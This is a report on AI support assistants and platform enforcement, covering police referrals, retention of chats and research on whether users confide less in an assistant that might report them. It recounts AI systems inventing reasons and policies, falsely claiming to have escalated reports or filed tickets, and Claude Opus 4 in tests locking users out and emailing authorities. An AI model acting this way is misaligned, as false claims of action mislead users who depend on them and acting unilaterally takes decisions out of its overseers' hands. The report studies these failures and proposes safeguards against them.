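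Separate storage would keep the chats that reviewers read away from ranking, advertising and the training of new models. It would not help catch a killer, but it would limit the harm from a false alarm. At OpenAI, people also read users' prompts to improve the models, which shows why separate storage is needed. Using leaked documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) found in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. A user may accept that someone will read a chat to prevent a murder and still object to someone reading it to improve the models.

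Authorities can demand any data a company has kept, whatever its internal storage rules, so the only sure protection is to delete chats quickly. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026 it received 146.

But short retention can hide warning signs that appear only across many conversations. It can also destroy chats that courts and investigators need after an attack, or the full exchange that an accused person needs for their defence. Keeping some chats longer than others would ease these problems. A platform could delete unflagged chats after a few weeks, delete flagged ones soon after a reviewer clears them, and keep both sides of any conversation that led to a ban or a referral until the appeal or court case is over. To recognise a banned user who comes back, it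 could keep a phone number or device identifier without the chats.

A count of referrals takes the least effort to share and threatens nobody's privacy, but a bare total is nearly useless. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, and no breakdown by country, type of threat or result. OpenAI linked to two cases as evidence that referrals help, and one was the Brazilian farmer's. If his 54 days in custody were continuous, he was arrested around 20 June, so his referral can't be among the 200 that OpenAI counted from July to September.

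OpenAI announced on 30 October that it would publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI also added milder responses than a ban or a referral. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A Canadian bill from June 2026 would require crisis protocols for chats about violence and self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

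OpenAI has not promised to include error rates in its report. To judge whether the scanning is worthwhile, outsiders would need to know how many chats the software flagged, how many of those a person read, how many users OpenAI banned or referred, and what the police found in each country. They would also need an estimate of how many cases OpenAI missed, which it could get by having reviewers read a random sample of those it decided not to refer.

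## What happens when an assistant claims knowledge or powers it does not have?

An assistant with no connection to enforcement will still answer questions about it. People have asked chatbots why an account disappeared, whether a complaint reached the company and what the company's rules are, and have received confident answers that weren't based on any record. Some of those answers later appeared in news reports, and an airline lost a legal case over one of them.

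### Grok explains its own suspension

On Monday 11 August 2025, X suspended the account from which Grok replies to users. Users put the suspension at under half an hour, according to Gizmodo (2025), and NDTV (2025) reports that the account came back with an offensive video attached to its timeline. X gave no official reason, so people asked Grok. Its replies included all of these:

- It had stated that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza.
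- It had broken X's rules on hateful conduct with replies that people saw as antisemitic.
- It had quoted American statistics on homicide by race, and many users had reported it (this one was in French).
- The cause might be "bugs or mass reports" (in Portuguese).
- It had identified a person in adult content.
- X had never suspended it, and the screenshot of the suspension was fake.

*Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) collects the French and Portuguese versions. The version about adult content comes from The London Economic (2025). The denial, which NDTV quotes, contradicted itself by beginning "I'm back and was never suspended".

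AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) quotes Grok's claims to a reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, that its blunt replies on Gaza had then set off hate speech flags, and that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". Elon Musk blamed the suspension on "a dumb error" and added that Grok did not actually know why it was suspended.

Musk had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and he didn't say what the error was. But Grok's replies support him on the narrower question of what it knew, because they would have agreed with each other if they had come from an enforcement record. Anyone can use this as a rough test by asking an assistant the same question in several new chats. Conflicting answers mean the assistant is guessing, though it may also be guessing when its answers agree.

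The adult content explanation has some outside support. According to The London Economic, Rolling Stone found that Grok's last reply before the suspension went to a user who wanted it to identify a woman in a pornographic video, although the last post before a suspension isn't always the cause. Even if this explanation was right, a user who received it had no way to know that it was more reliable than the others Grok gave.

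Reporters had the same difficulty. The Hill had received no answer from X's press team, and its article *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) instead quoted Grok's reply, calling it a "statement". The reply first described the reason as unclear, but then repeated the Gaza explanation. Near the top of its article, Gizmodo gives "inappropriate posts" as X's reason for the suspension, but elsewhere the phrase appears only in one of Grok's replies, alongside two other replies that contradict it.

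### Where these answers come from

A language model can give a reason for a suspension even when its input doesn't include the suspension log. It generates words that plausibly follow the question, and a reason plausibly follows "Why were you suspended?" PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool* likewise describes Grok as parroting the sort of reason people give for a suspension.

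The reply in The Hill refers to Grok in the third person and cites what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts", so it was probably a summary of posts about Grok. Guesses can become circular when Grok offers a reason, users share screenshots of it, and a later reply treats those posts as evidence.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". The AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have modified its instructions. His question called for a name, and Grok gave the most famous one available, naming Musk as the "most likely" culprit, AFP reports.

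A model also can't reliably find the cause of a fault by examining itself. In a statement that Rizwan quotes, xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to an update in other code, "independent of the underlying language model". Meta gave a similar explanation for the Instagram thefts. A model may have no information about a fault in other software, and it may not have access to its own past posts either. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that Grok insisted a screenshot of one of its posts was fabricated, although the journalist had a screen recording of the original.

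An assistant's guess looks official because of the name on the reply. xAI published its July apology through the same account that posts Grok's automatic replies, so readers had to work out which posts came from people at the company. The same confusion returned around New Year, after Grok had produced sexualised images of children. Grok posted an apology saying that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had prompted Grok to write it, and that xAI had been silent for days. CBS News nevertheless treated Grok's posts about the images as an admission, including one that said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. Fortune (2026) got an automated reply when it asked xAI for comment, and a reporter in that position can only quote the chatbot or print nothing from the company's side.

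### A lockout that Grok could only guess at

In November 2024, X began repeatedly asking Cathy Vogan, a producer at the news site Consortium News, to prove that she was human. After two weeks, it permanently suspended her, and she lost 15 years of posts, including almost 3,000 films and images. X kept charging her for a Premium subscription. Her appeals produced only automated replies, so she asked Grok, and published the conversation in April 2025 (Vogan, *X Made Me Dark*).

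Vogan first asked Grok whether sending several copied messages in quick succession could look like a bot's work, and Grok replied that it "absolutely could". When she explained that she had sent only about ten, to close contacts, Grok rightly answered that ten messages shouldn't be enough and that, without details from X, the cause was "hard to pin down". But it then offered theories about glitches, oversensitive filters and an understaffed appeals team, and a little later, with no new evidence, it wrote about "bot-detection gone haywire, as we suspect". Vogan, who called Grok her only friend left on X, concluded that overzealous bot detection had probably caught her.

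She may well be right, since the constant demands to prove she was human suggest the same thing. But she knew about those demands before she asked. If she based her next appeal on Grok's theory and it was wrong, she would be defending herself against an accusation X had never made. Grok also suggested that she contact Musk or other leaders at X from a new account if she could, even though X's rules forbid opening another account to get around a suspension.

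Vogan needed to see the record. A read-only view with one line naming the rule and the behaviour that broke it would have been more informative than the several pages she got from Grok. X's Under the Hood page might not have helped her even if it had existed at the time, because it requires recent posts and a suspended user can't post.

### The promise to Ashley St. Clair

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, wanted Grok to stop making sexualised images of her at other users' request. She told CBS that when she complained, Grok acknowledged her refusal and promised that it would "no longer produce these images". It went on to make more of them, some more explicit than before, according to a PBS report by Landers, Cuevas and Craig of 16 January 2026. St. Clair had sued xAI in the New York Supreme Court on 15 January, according to the Wikipedia article *Grok sexual deepfake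 scandal*.

If her account is accurate, there is a simple explanation for the broken promise. Grok wrote it in reply to her, while the next request came from somebody else in another conversation. The text that the model received with that request probably included neither her refusal nor its own promise. And if it had, the promise would still have been only a piece of text that a user could try to argue the model out of. To make it true, X would have needed something like this:

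1. Staff or software confirm that the person complaining is the person in the pictures.
2. The platform adds her to a register of people who have refused.
3. Ordinary software compares every image request, from any user, with the register before the image model receives it.
4. The assistant confirms the block only after the register has accepted her entry.

Step 3 is difficult because face-matching software makes mistakes and the platform would have to store biometric data about the people who have most reason to distrust it. A general ban on undressing real people in photographs would need no register and no prior complaint. X moved partway toward such a ban that week, when Musk announced that it would block images of people in revealing clothing where the law prohibits such images. Landers and colleagues add that the separate Grok Imagine app continued to generate explicit images.

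### Reports that nobody received

A false promise can do more harm when it concerns a report, because the user may stop looking for another way to get help.

In May 2025, weeks of conversation with ChatGPT left Allan Brooks believing that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks doubted this and asked whether it was true. ChatGPT assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had also sent one manually. A few hours later it described the conversation as marked for human review.

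None of this was true. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and checked the claims with OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks had asked ChatGPT again, as a sensible person would if a colleague made a doubtful claim, but the second answer came from the same model as the first.

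He then emailed OpenAI's support team, which told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. But his email did reach the company, and a user who had believed ChatGPT might never have sent one.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) studied incidents that people had described on X and found nearly 700 between October 2025 and March 2026. In one similar case, a user spent months submitting edits to Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, through chats with Grok. Grok supplied ticket numbers, promised answers within 48 to 72 hours and described human teams that would handle the edits. When the user confronted it, Grok admitted that the chats had no connection to any review, according to Common Dreams (2026).

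The confession is weak evidence, since the same process produced the ticket numbers. Grokipedia does have a separate review process, which Lawfare (2026) describes as having a form on the site, a visible queue and a public log of suggestions for each article. The user had been talking to an assistant that shared the encyclopedia's brand but, as far as anyone can tell, had no access to its queue.

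Shaffer Shane and colleagues class such cases as scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The user agreed, and thought that Grok was "clearly programmed like that". A more mundane explanation is that support conversations often include ticket numbers and waiting times, so a model that continues one will tend to produce them. Posts on X aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but the answer affects how to fix the problem. If the model makes false promises only because its instructions don't say that it can't submit edits, adding a sentence saying so may be enough. But if its training rewarded answers that keep users happy, it may keep making those promises even with the added sentence.

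Chatbots also send people to real organisations that can't help them. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) reports that ChatGPT directed some people with technical problems to a newsroom. Grok did better in January 2026, when a user claimed to have spent days alerting xAI to the images of children without getting a response. Ars Technica reports that Grok recommended the FBI and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Both organisations could act, and Grok claimed no power of its own in recommending them.

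### Who answers for an invented policy?

When chatbots lack an answer, they sometimes invent one that sounds like policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for these inventions. One of the best-known examples came from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In April 2025, some customers found that using Cursor on a second computer logged them out of the first. When one of them emailed support, the chatbot's reply, signed "Sam", falsely said that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure.

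Sam was an AI model, and Cursor had no such policy. The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where other programmers, many of whom work on several machines, said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then said the bot was wrong and a change to login security had probably caused the problem. The company refunded the customer and began labeling support emails written by AI.

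As with Grok's suspension, the model gave an explanation for a real event without any record of its cause. Sam's explanation was much more believable because Sam gave only one, and it came from an official support address in answer to a private question. Software companies do sell single-device licences, so the customer had no reason to doubt it.

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a similarly believable answer, that he could claim the bereavement discount after his trip. The British Columbia small claims tribunal that heard his case treated the answer as negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned roughly that an airline owes its customers reasonable care in what it tells them, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt lost money because he reasonably relied on its false answer.

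Air Canada suggested in its defence that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, saying that a chatbot is just another part of the company's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, or should know which to believe. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

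The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a platform whose support assistant gives a suspended user the wrong deadline for her appeal. Her loss would be harder to calculate than Moffatt's, which was the difference between two fares, because a lost account has no published price.

### Lists, refusals, links and a separate voice

Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. The list should come from the same file that gives the model its tools, because a list maintained by hand will soon be out of date. The list would help the model answer "Can you escalate this?" correctly, but it is still an instruction in a prompt, which the model can fail to follow.

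Tests can show how often an assistant claims powers it lacks, if they are large enough. Suppose a platform removes the reporting tool, asks the assistant 300 times to report something, and gets an honest answer every time. An assistant that makes a false promise 1% of the time would pass this test about once in twenty tries, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If 100,000 people a day made such requests, a 1% rate would leave 1,000 of them waiting for a review that nobody had scheduled.

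It would be safer for the platform's own software, rather than the model, to confirm reports. When a report goes through, the software would show a receipt outside the assistant's message, with a number the user can look up. Users would learn that if there is no receipt, no report was filed. The software could also hold back any reply containing a ticket number that isn't in the database, but this check would miss vaguer promises such as "I've passed this on to the team", so the receipt would be the main safeguard.

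Grok would have prevented most of the confusion over its suspension if it had refused to guess at the reasons. It could have said simply and truthfully, "I can't see why X did this." But people in Vogan's position also want to talk the problem through, and some of what Grok told her about spam filters in general was useful. An assistant can explain which behaviour a rule covers and still decline to say which rule was applied to her. This is hard to keep up in a long conversation, though. Grok told Vogan early on that it couldn't pin down the cause, but still discussed it for pages.

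When a real record exists, linking to it is the best remedy, because users get an answer instead of a guess. But the record has to be current. In a Lawfare podcast, DiResta and Robertson say that Grokipedia's review queue froze around 24 April 2026, with more than 13,000 suggestions stuck "in review" and no notice to users. An assistant that linked to the queue would have sent people to an inactive page that looked active.

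Something similar happened in August 2026, when Grok's website gave some users paragraphs of nonsense. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch article, reports that Grok's X account called this a rare temporary fault and added that xAI's official status page showed no incidents. Either the page omitted the fault or Grok misreported what the page showed. Displaying the original record beside the assistant's summary, with the time it was last updated, would help with both problems.

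A separate official voice is the easiest remedy to set up. The company posts its own statements from an account that no model writes for, and labels the assistant's replies as automatic. Cursor's label would have warned the customer that Sam might be wrong. A label doesn't necessarily release the company from what its assistant tells people, since the tribunal in Moffatt's case expected the airline to make its chatbot accurate, not to leave customers to check it. The company also has to use the official account. X never published a statement naming the error that took Grok offline, though one sentence would have ended most of the speculation that afternoon.

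## Do users trust and confide in an assistant less when it might report them?

To describe its assistant honestly, a platform would have to tell users when the assistant can report them, and some users would probably then tell it less. Nobody knows how many, because no published experiment seems to have measured what a random group of users disclosed after being told that a chatbot might report them. Existing studies address slightly different questions, or concern people dealing with police, doctors and governments.

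### What people tell chatbots, and who they think can read it

Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. In this group, 39% tell AI things they would not tell other people. Only 31% trust completely or quite a lot that their conversations are private, while 39% trust this a little or not at all. That makes it look as if people confide regardless of privacy, but the pattern changes when the answers are split by how much people use AI:

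| AI use | Tell AI things they would not tell people | Mostly trust that chats are private | Trust this little or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14% | 8% | 65% |
| Moderate | 34% | 24% | 41% |
| High | 53% | 47% | 28% |

Confiding and trust in privacy rise together, as we would expect if fear of exposure kept light users quiet. But the survey can't prove that fear is the cause, because people who enjoy talking to AI may simply use it more, tell it more and worry less about privacy as a result.

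Many users also don't know what can happen to their chats. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from the people close to them. Only 25% of respondents knew that courts or the police could demand chat records, CyberInsider reports. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and it did not weight its sample of 1,944 adults, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*. But the 32% figure is plausible, since Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* (2025) found the same share in a poll of 353 Americans about the previous 30 days.

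Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for their mental health. Participants wrongly believed that the law protected these chats as it does sessions with a licensed therapist. How much people disclose today is therefore a poor guide to how much they would disclose if they knew the rules.

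Surveys of users also miss people who avoid chatbots because of this worry. About half of American adults never use chatbots, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026). Lack of interest is the most common major reason, given by 60% of non-users, but privacy matters to many of them too.

### Experiments on who is listening

In the closest experiment, reported in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that software controlled the interviewer, and others that a colleague in another room was watching and choosing its replies. Each story was true for some of the people told it and false for the rest. Those who believed a person was watching reported being more afraid to disclose things about themselves and tried harder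 to make a good impression. Whether a person was actually watching made no difference to either.

The experiment isolates one effect that a notice about human review would have, the belief that someone is listening. But the listener was a stranger with no power to punish anyone. The researchers also excluded people who didn't believe what they had been told, though a real notice would reach sceptics too. After the main exclusions, only 154 of the 239 recruits remained.

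A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (2025), Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script, one called "Chatbot D12" and the other presented as a human assistant named Sam. Participants disclosed more to Sam. With so small a sample this could be chance, but a human listener can comfort people as well as judge them. Human review may therefore not put users off by itself, and what the reviewer can do to them may matter more.

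In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo says people confide in chatbots because they believe a non-human won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school or workplace against them. An assistant that reports users could turn others against them even if it doesn't judge them.

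Researchers have also asked people to rate hypothetical ways of handling chats. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users that varied seven features of a data transfer. Informed consent and the removal of identifying details changed how acceptable people found the transfer, but who received the data did not. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, asked 157 people to rate 12 scenarios each. People were less willing to join a study when more parties could access the data or it was stored for longer, but their willingness did not depend on whether a company or the federal government managed the model.

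These results suggest that users care less about which office receives a chat than about whether they agreed to share it and whether the recipient can identify them. A report to the police has to identify the user, and hardly anyone would consent to it at the time. Still, the participants were judging descriptions and had nothing at stake.

### People in crisis

Fear of being reported matters most among people whose disclosures might lead to an intervention. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for support. Of these, 21.3% turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's, if they were admitted to a hospital.

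That is a sizeable minority, but only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason, while 49.0% gave one to do with their relationships with other people, such as not wanting to be a burden. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), an earlier survey of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, likewise found that 33% had feared human judgement and 26% had not wanted to burden anyone. A visit from the police would bring both the judgement and the burden on others that these people wanted to avoid.

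Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies an AI could give to someone thinking about suicide. They turned the rankings into a score from −3 to +3, where a positive score means the participant preferred crisis resources or a handover to a person, and a negative score means they preferred the AI to keep talking with them. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had had them, and +0.07 among people with at least two markers of risk. The people these measures are meant to protect were the least keen on them, and a helpline number is much milder than a report to the police.

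### Readers who knew about surveillance

Some of the best-known evidence on surveillance and behaviour comes from Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's leaks about American internet surveillance in June 2013. Views fell at once, by about 20% according to Reuters, and their rising trend became a falling one. This kind of retreat from lawful behaviour out of fear of the consequences is called a chilling effect.

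Penney measured what people did, which most of the chatbot studies do not, but view counts can't show who stopped reading or why. Everyone also heard about the leaks at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Penney partly made up for this by looking at less sensitive articles, but news also drives interest in terrorism. For example, fighting in Gaza in November 2012 would have sent many people to the article on Hamas and made views the following summer look low.

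Wikipedia readers and the assistant's users have one thing in common: they learned that somebody might be recording their lawful curiosity. A novelist using the assistant to research a massacre could react as the Wikipedia readers did. But reading an article isn't confiding, and those readers could get the same information elsewhere, while a user locked out of an account has only one support service to turn to.

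A more recent study by Festic, Buchi and colleagues avoids some of these problems. It was a field experiment that followed a representative sample over time to study dataveillance, the automated monitoring of people's data. Exposure to dataveillance made individuals less comfortable with sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things online. Yet people with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than people with less. The effect seems to be real but subtle, and people can feel uneasy about sharing something and still share it.

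### Services that share data with immigration enforcement

Immigrants without legal status face a choice more like the one a reporting assistant would create, because using a service they need may get them punished. Advocates therefore call for firewalls, rules that stop hospitals, schools or police from passing people's details to immigration authorities.

In a 2019 survey experiment, Tom Wong and colleagues asked 594 undocumented Mexicans in the San Diego area how they would behave, after telling some that local police worked with immigration enforcement and others that they did not. Those told that the police did were 61% less likely than the others to say they would report a crime they had witnessed, and 43% less likely to say they would report one against themselves.

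Actual behaviour has changed less. Elisa Jácome's *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting* (2022) studied Dallas after a federal programme in 2015 narrowed enforcement to people convicted of serious crimes. Crime reports from Hispanic residents rose by about 4%. But most of those residents had no reason to fear deportation. If people at risk made one fifth of the reports and accounted for the whole increase, their own reporting would have risen by about 20%. An average over all of a platform's users could hide a similar effect on the few who have something to fear.

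The fear also affects people who are not at risk. In *Inside the Refrigerator* (2014), Tara Watson found that stricter immigration enforcement reduced enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, among children of non-citizens, even when the children were citizens. Watson studied enforcement in general, so her finding doesn't show what data sharing alone would do.

Undocumented patients differ from an assistant's users in two ways. They risk deportation, which is far worse than losing an Instagram account. They may also reveal their status just by turning up and giving an address, whereas a user can ask a support assistant for a password reset without revealing anything else. The effect should therefore be much weaker for most support requests. It could be just as strong for a user with a violent fantasy, who stands to lose more than an account.

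### The therapist who testifies

Psychiatry deals with this conflict by having different people treat patients and evaluate them for courts. In *On Wearing Two Hats* (1997), Larry Strasburger, Thomas Gutheil and Archie Brodsky argued that a therapist should not also evaluate the same patient for a court. A therapist works from the patient's own account, keeps it confidential and tries to help. A court's evaluator checks the account against other evidence, must warn that it isn't confidential, and may reach a conclusion that harms the person. If one doctor does both, a patient who speaks freely may supply evidence against herself, and she will hold back if she realises this.

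A support assistant has the same conflict if it helps a suspended user write her appeal and also searches what she writes for new offences. If she mentions a second account, she is in the patient's position. But Strasburger and colleagues reasoned from clinical practice and did not measure how much patients withheld. The comparison is also weaker for a password tool, because few people form a bond with one.

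The rule also supports complete isolation less than it first appears to. Therapists in many places may or must break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone, and people still go to therapy. A psychiatrist also can't forget a confession at will, whereas a platform can build an assistant whose conversations never reach the enforcement team.

### When Claude Opus 4 contacted the authorities

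In May 2025, many people first learned that an AI model might report wrongdoing on its own initiative. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and law enforcement when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. In one test, it tried to alert regulators to apparently falsified data from a drug trial.

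The tests used invented wrongdoing, gave the model access to a command line, and included instructions such as to act boldly. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the model's behaviour in a social media post without making this context clear. He then deleted the post and explained that the behaviour was not a feature and didn't happen in normal use.

By then critics were treating such reporting as a risk to any customer. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called it a betrayal of trust. Others worried that a model would misread an innocent request and call the police. An ordinary chat assistant has no tool for contacting the police, although the company behind it can still report users to them, as OpenAI does.

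The reaction shows that the idea of an AI informer alarmed people in the industry. It doesn't show that anyone confided less, because nobody seems to have compared conversations from before and after. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes a participant who still trusted Anthropic enough to use Claude for almost everything related to mental health, because they considered its privacy protections better. Such choices complicate the question, since a user who distrusts one assistant may confide just as much in another.

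The critics identified a risk that matters on a platform. A fraud investigator, a journalist and a fraudster may all paste the same suspicious document into a chat. If the assistant could report people without a human check, the investigator and the journalist would have good reason to stop using it.

### People who confide anyway

People already disclose a great deal to companies they don't trust, which is the strongest evidence against a large chilling effect. Among the 300 ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 82% rated their conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and most doubted that the conversations would stay private. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third their finances. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey of 846 adults in China in which many people gave a chatbot medical information despite strong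 concerns, because it was convenient and they believed, sometimes wrongly, that it would keep the information confidential. They found disclosure much less acceptable if someone would store or share the data.

In the interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care*, people who understood more about how companies use chats were not reliably more worried or more careful. Their options depended on the settings the companies offered. This weakens the prediction that a notice would stop users from confiding, although learning that a chat may train a model is very different from learning that it may lead to a police visit.

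Some users might trust a platform more if it acted on threats. A woman whose former partner is planning to hurt her has an obvious interest in his assistant reporting him. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 20% of 1,003 American adults said technology companies had a greater duty to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 62% put customers' privacy first. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people who used AI for emotional support rated crisis detection very important (4.16 out of 5). When they ranked the six replies to a suicidal message, 21.8% put an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% put it last. These figures show some demand for an assistant that gets other people involved, but not that trust rises after a platform reports someone.

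### Trust the assistant hasn't earned

Users' trust is warranted when the assistant handles what they tell it in the way they expect. A platform can raise trust without earning it, for instance by making the assistant friendlier while still sending their chats to the same places.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a chatbot can get users to disclose personal data. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with four sets of instructions. The first was an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to collect personal data. The second asked for it directly, and the third answered the user's question before asking. The fourth also sympathised, told stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

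The instructions had a very large effect, accounting for roughly 43% of the variation in participants' ranks by amount disclosed (calculated from the published test statistic). Participants disclosed the most to the two blunter chatbots, but found them riskier and more often gave them false information. They disclosed less to the sympathetic chatbot, though still much more than to the ordinary one, and trusted it just as much as the ordinary one. The sympathetic chatbot's assurance of confidentiality was only text the prompt had asked for, much like an assistant's promise to escalate a complaint it can't escalate.

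If a platform's friendly assistant could also report users, some would confide in it only because they didn't know that. Surveys might then find high trust and plenty of disclosure, which researchers might wrongly take as evidence that reporting does no harm. Simple beliefs about how a chatbot handles data can also raise trust. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) found that people had simpler ideas about how data moves through third-party chatbots than through a company's own, and trusted the third-party ones more.

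When users disclose less after an honest notice, it is not always a loss. If a user doesn't mention a second account because she now understands that the platform could use it against her, the notice has worked. But if she also leaves out the holiday that would have explained a strange login, that is a loss, because the assistant can't help her.

### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test needs real stakes and a truthful notice about whether the assistant might report users. Researchers could set up a small social network for two weeks and pay volunteers to post every day. Volunteers would be forbidden to open second accounts, and they would lose money for each day they missed unless they asked a support assistant to excuse it. Some would then have a reason to mention an illness or a family problem, and some would have broken the rule on accounts, which the researchers could see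 in the network's records.

Before the chat, software would show each volunteer one of four notices at random:

| Notice | What happens to the chat |
|---|---|
| Only the support service uses what you write. | It stays in the support system, and the researchers delete it after the study. |
| Staff may read this chat to improve the service. | Staff read it, but it doesn't affect the account. |
| We may use what you write to enforce our rules. | Admitting to a second account costs part of the payment. |
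| We report threats to life to the police, and use nothing you write against your account. | It stays in the support system unless it contains a credible threat. |

An ethics board would probably require the researchers to act on threats to life in every group and to say so in the consent form. The last notice therefore tests the effect of showing that exception on the screen.

Fewer people will admit to a second account when it costs them money, which would surprise nobody. The more useful result is whether they also stop mentioning harmless private facts that would get their missed days excused. Suppose 39% mention such a fact under the first notice, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 34% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need for each notice is about:

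n = 7.84 × (0.39 × 0.61 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 0.05² ≈ 1,450

That makes 5,800 volunteers in all. Detecting a fall to 29% would take only about 350 per notice. The analysis should include everyone who saw a notice, whether or not they believed it, and a separate question should check who understood it.

Half of each group would get a friendly assistant and half a neutral one. Afterwards, the researchers would show all the volunteers where their disclosures had gone and ask which they would withdraw. If people disclosed more to the friendly assistant and then wanted to withdraw more of what they had said, the extra trust was unwarranted.

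If the enforcement notice made users withhold harmless facts and the notice about threats did not, platforms would have a good reason to keep support chats separate from routine enforcement while still reporting threats to life. If neither notice had much effect on what users shared, the case for separation would have to rest on security, privacy and fairness.

The experiment could not reproduce the fear of losing an account with 15 years of posts, and it would be unethical to run it on people in crisis. To study them, a company such as OpenAI could check whether conversations about violence or suicide became rarer or vaguer after news coverage of its referrals. That comparison would have the same weakness as Penney's, because news of a school shooting also changes what people want to talk about.

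## What do users lose when the assistant cannot change a moderation decision?

When Meta bans someone by mistake, its support assistant can't lift the ban. According to Meta's list of the assistant's abilities, in moderation cases it only explains decisions, describes appeal options and tracks appeals. A picture on the same page shows a button for requesting a review. Someone who can no longer log in may not get even this help, because Meta offers the assistant to logged-out users only in limited cases.

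### Bans without an explanation

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells her story from a New York Times article of 21 July, for which the newspaper raised five accounts with Meta. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never told Hanson which post was the problem, so she had to appeal without knowing what she was supposed to have done.

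Meta also banned an influencer, restored him, banned him again days later over copyright, and restored him again. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals. Spammers can sign petitions too, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many bans were wrong.

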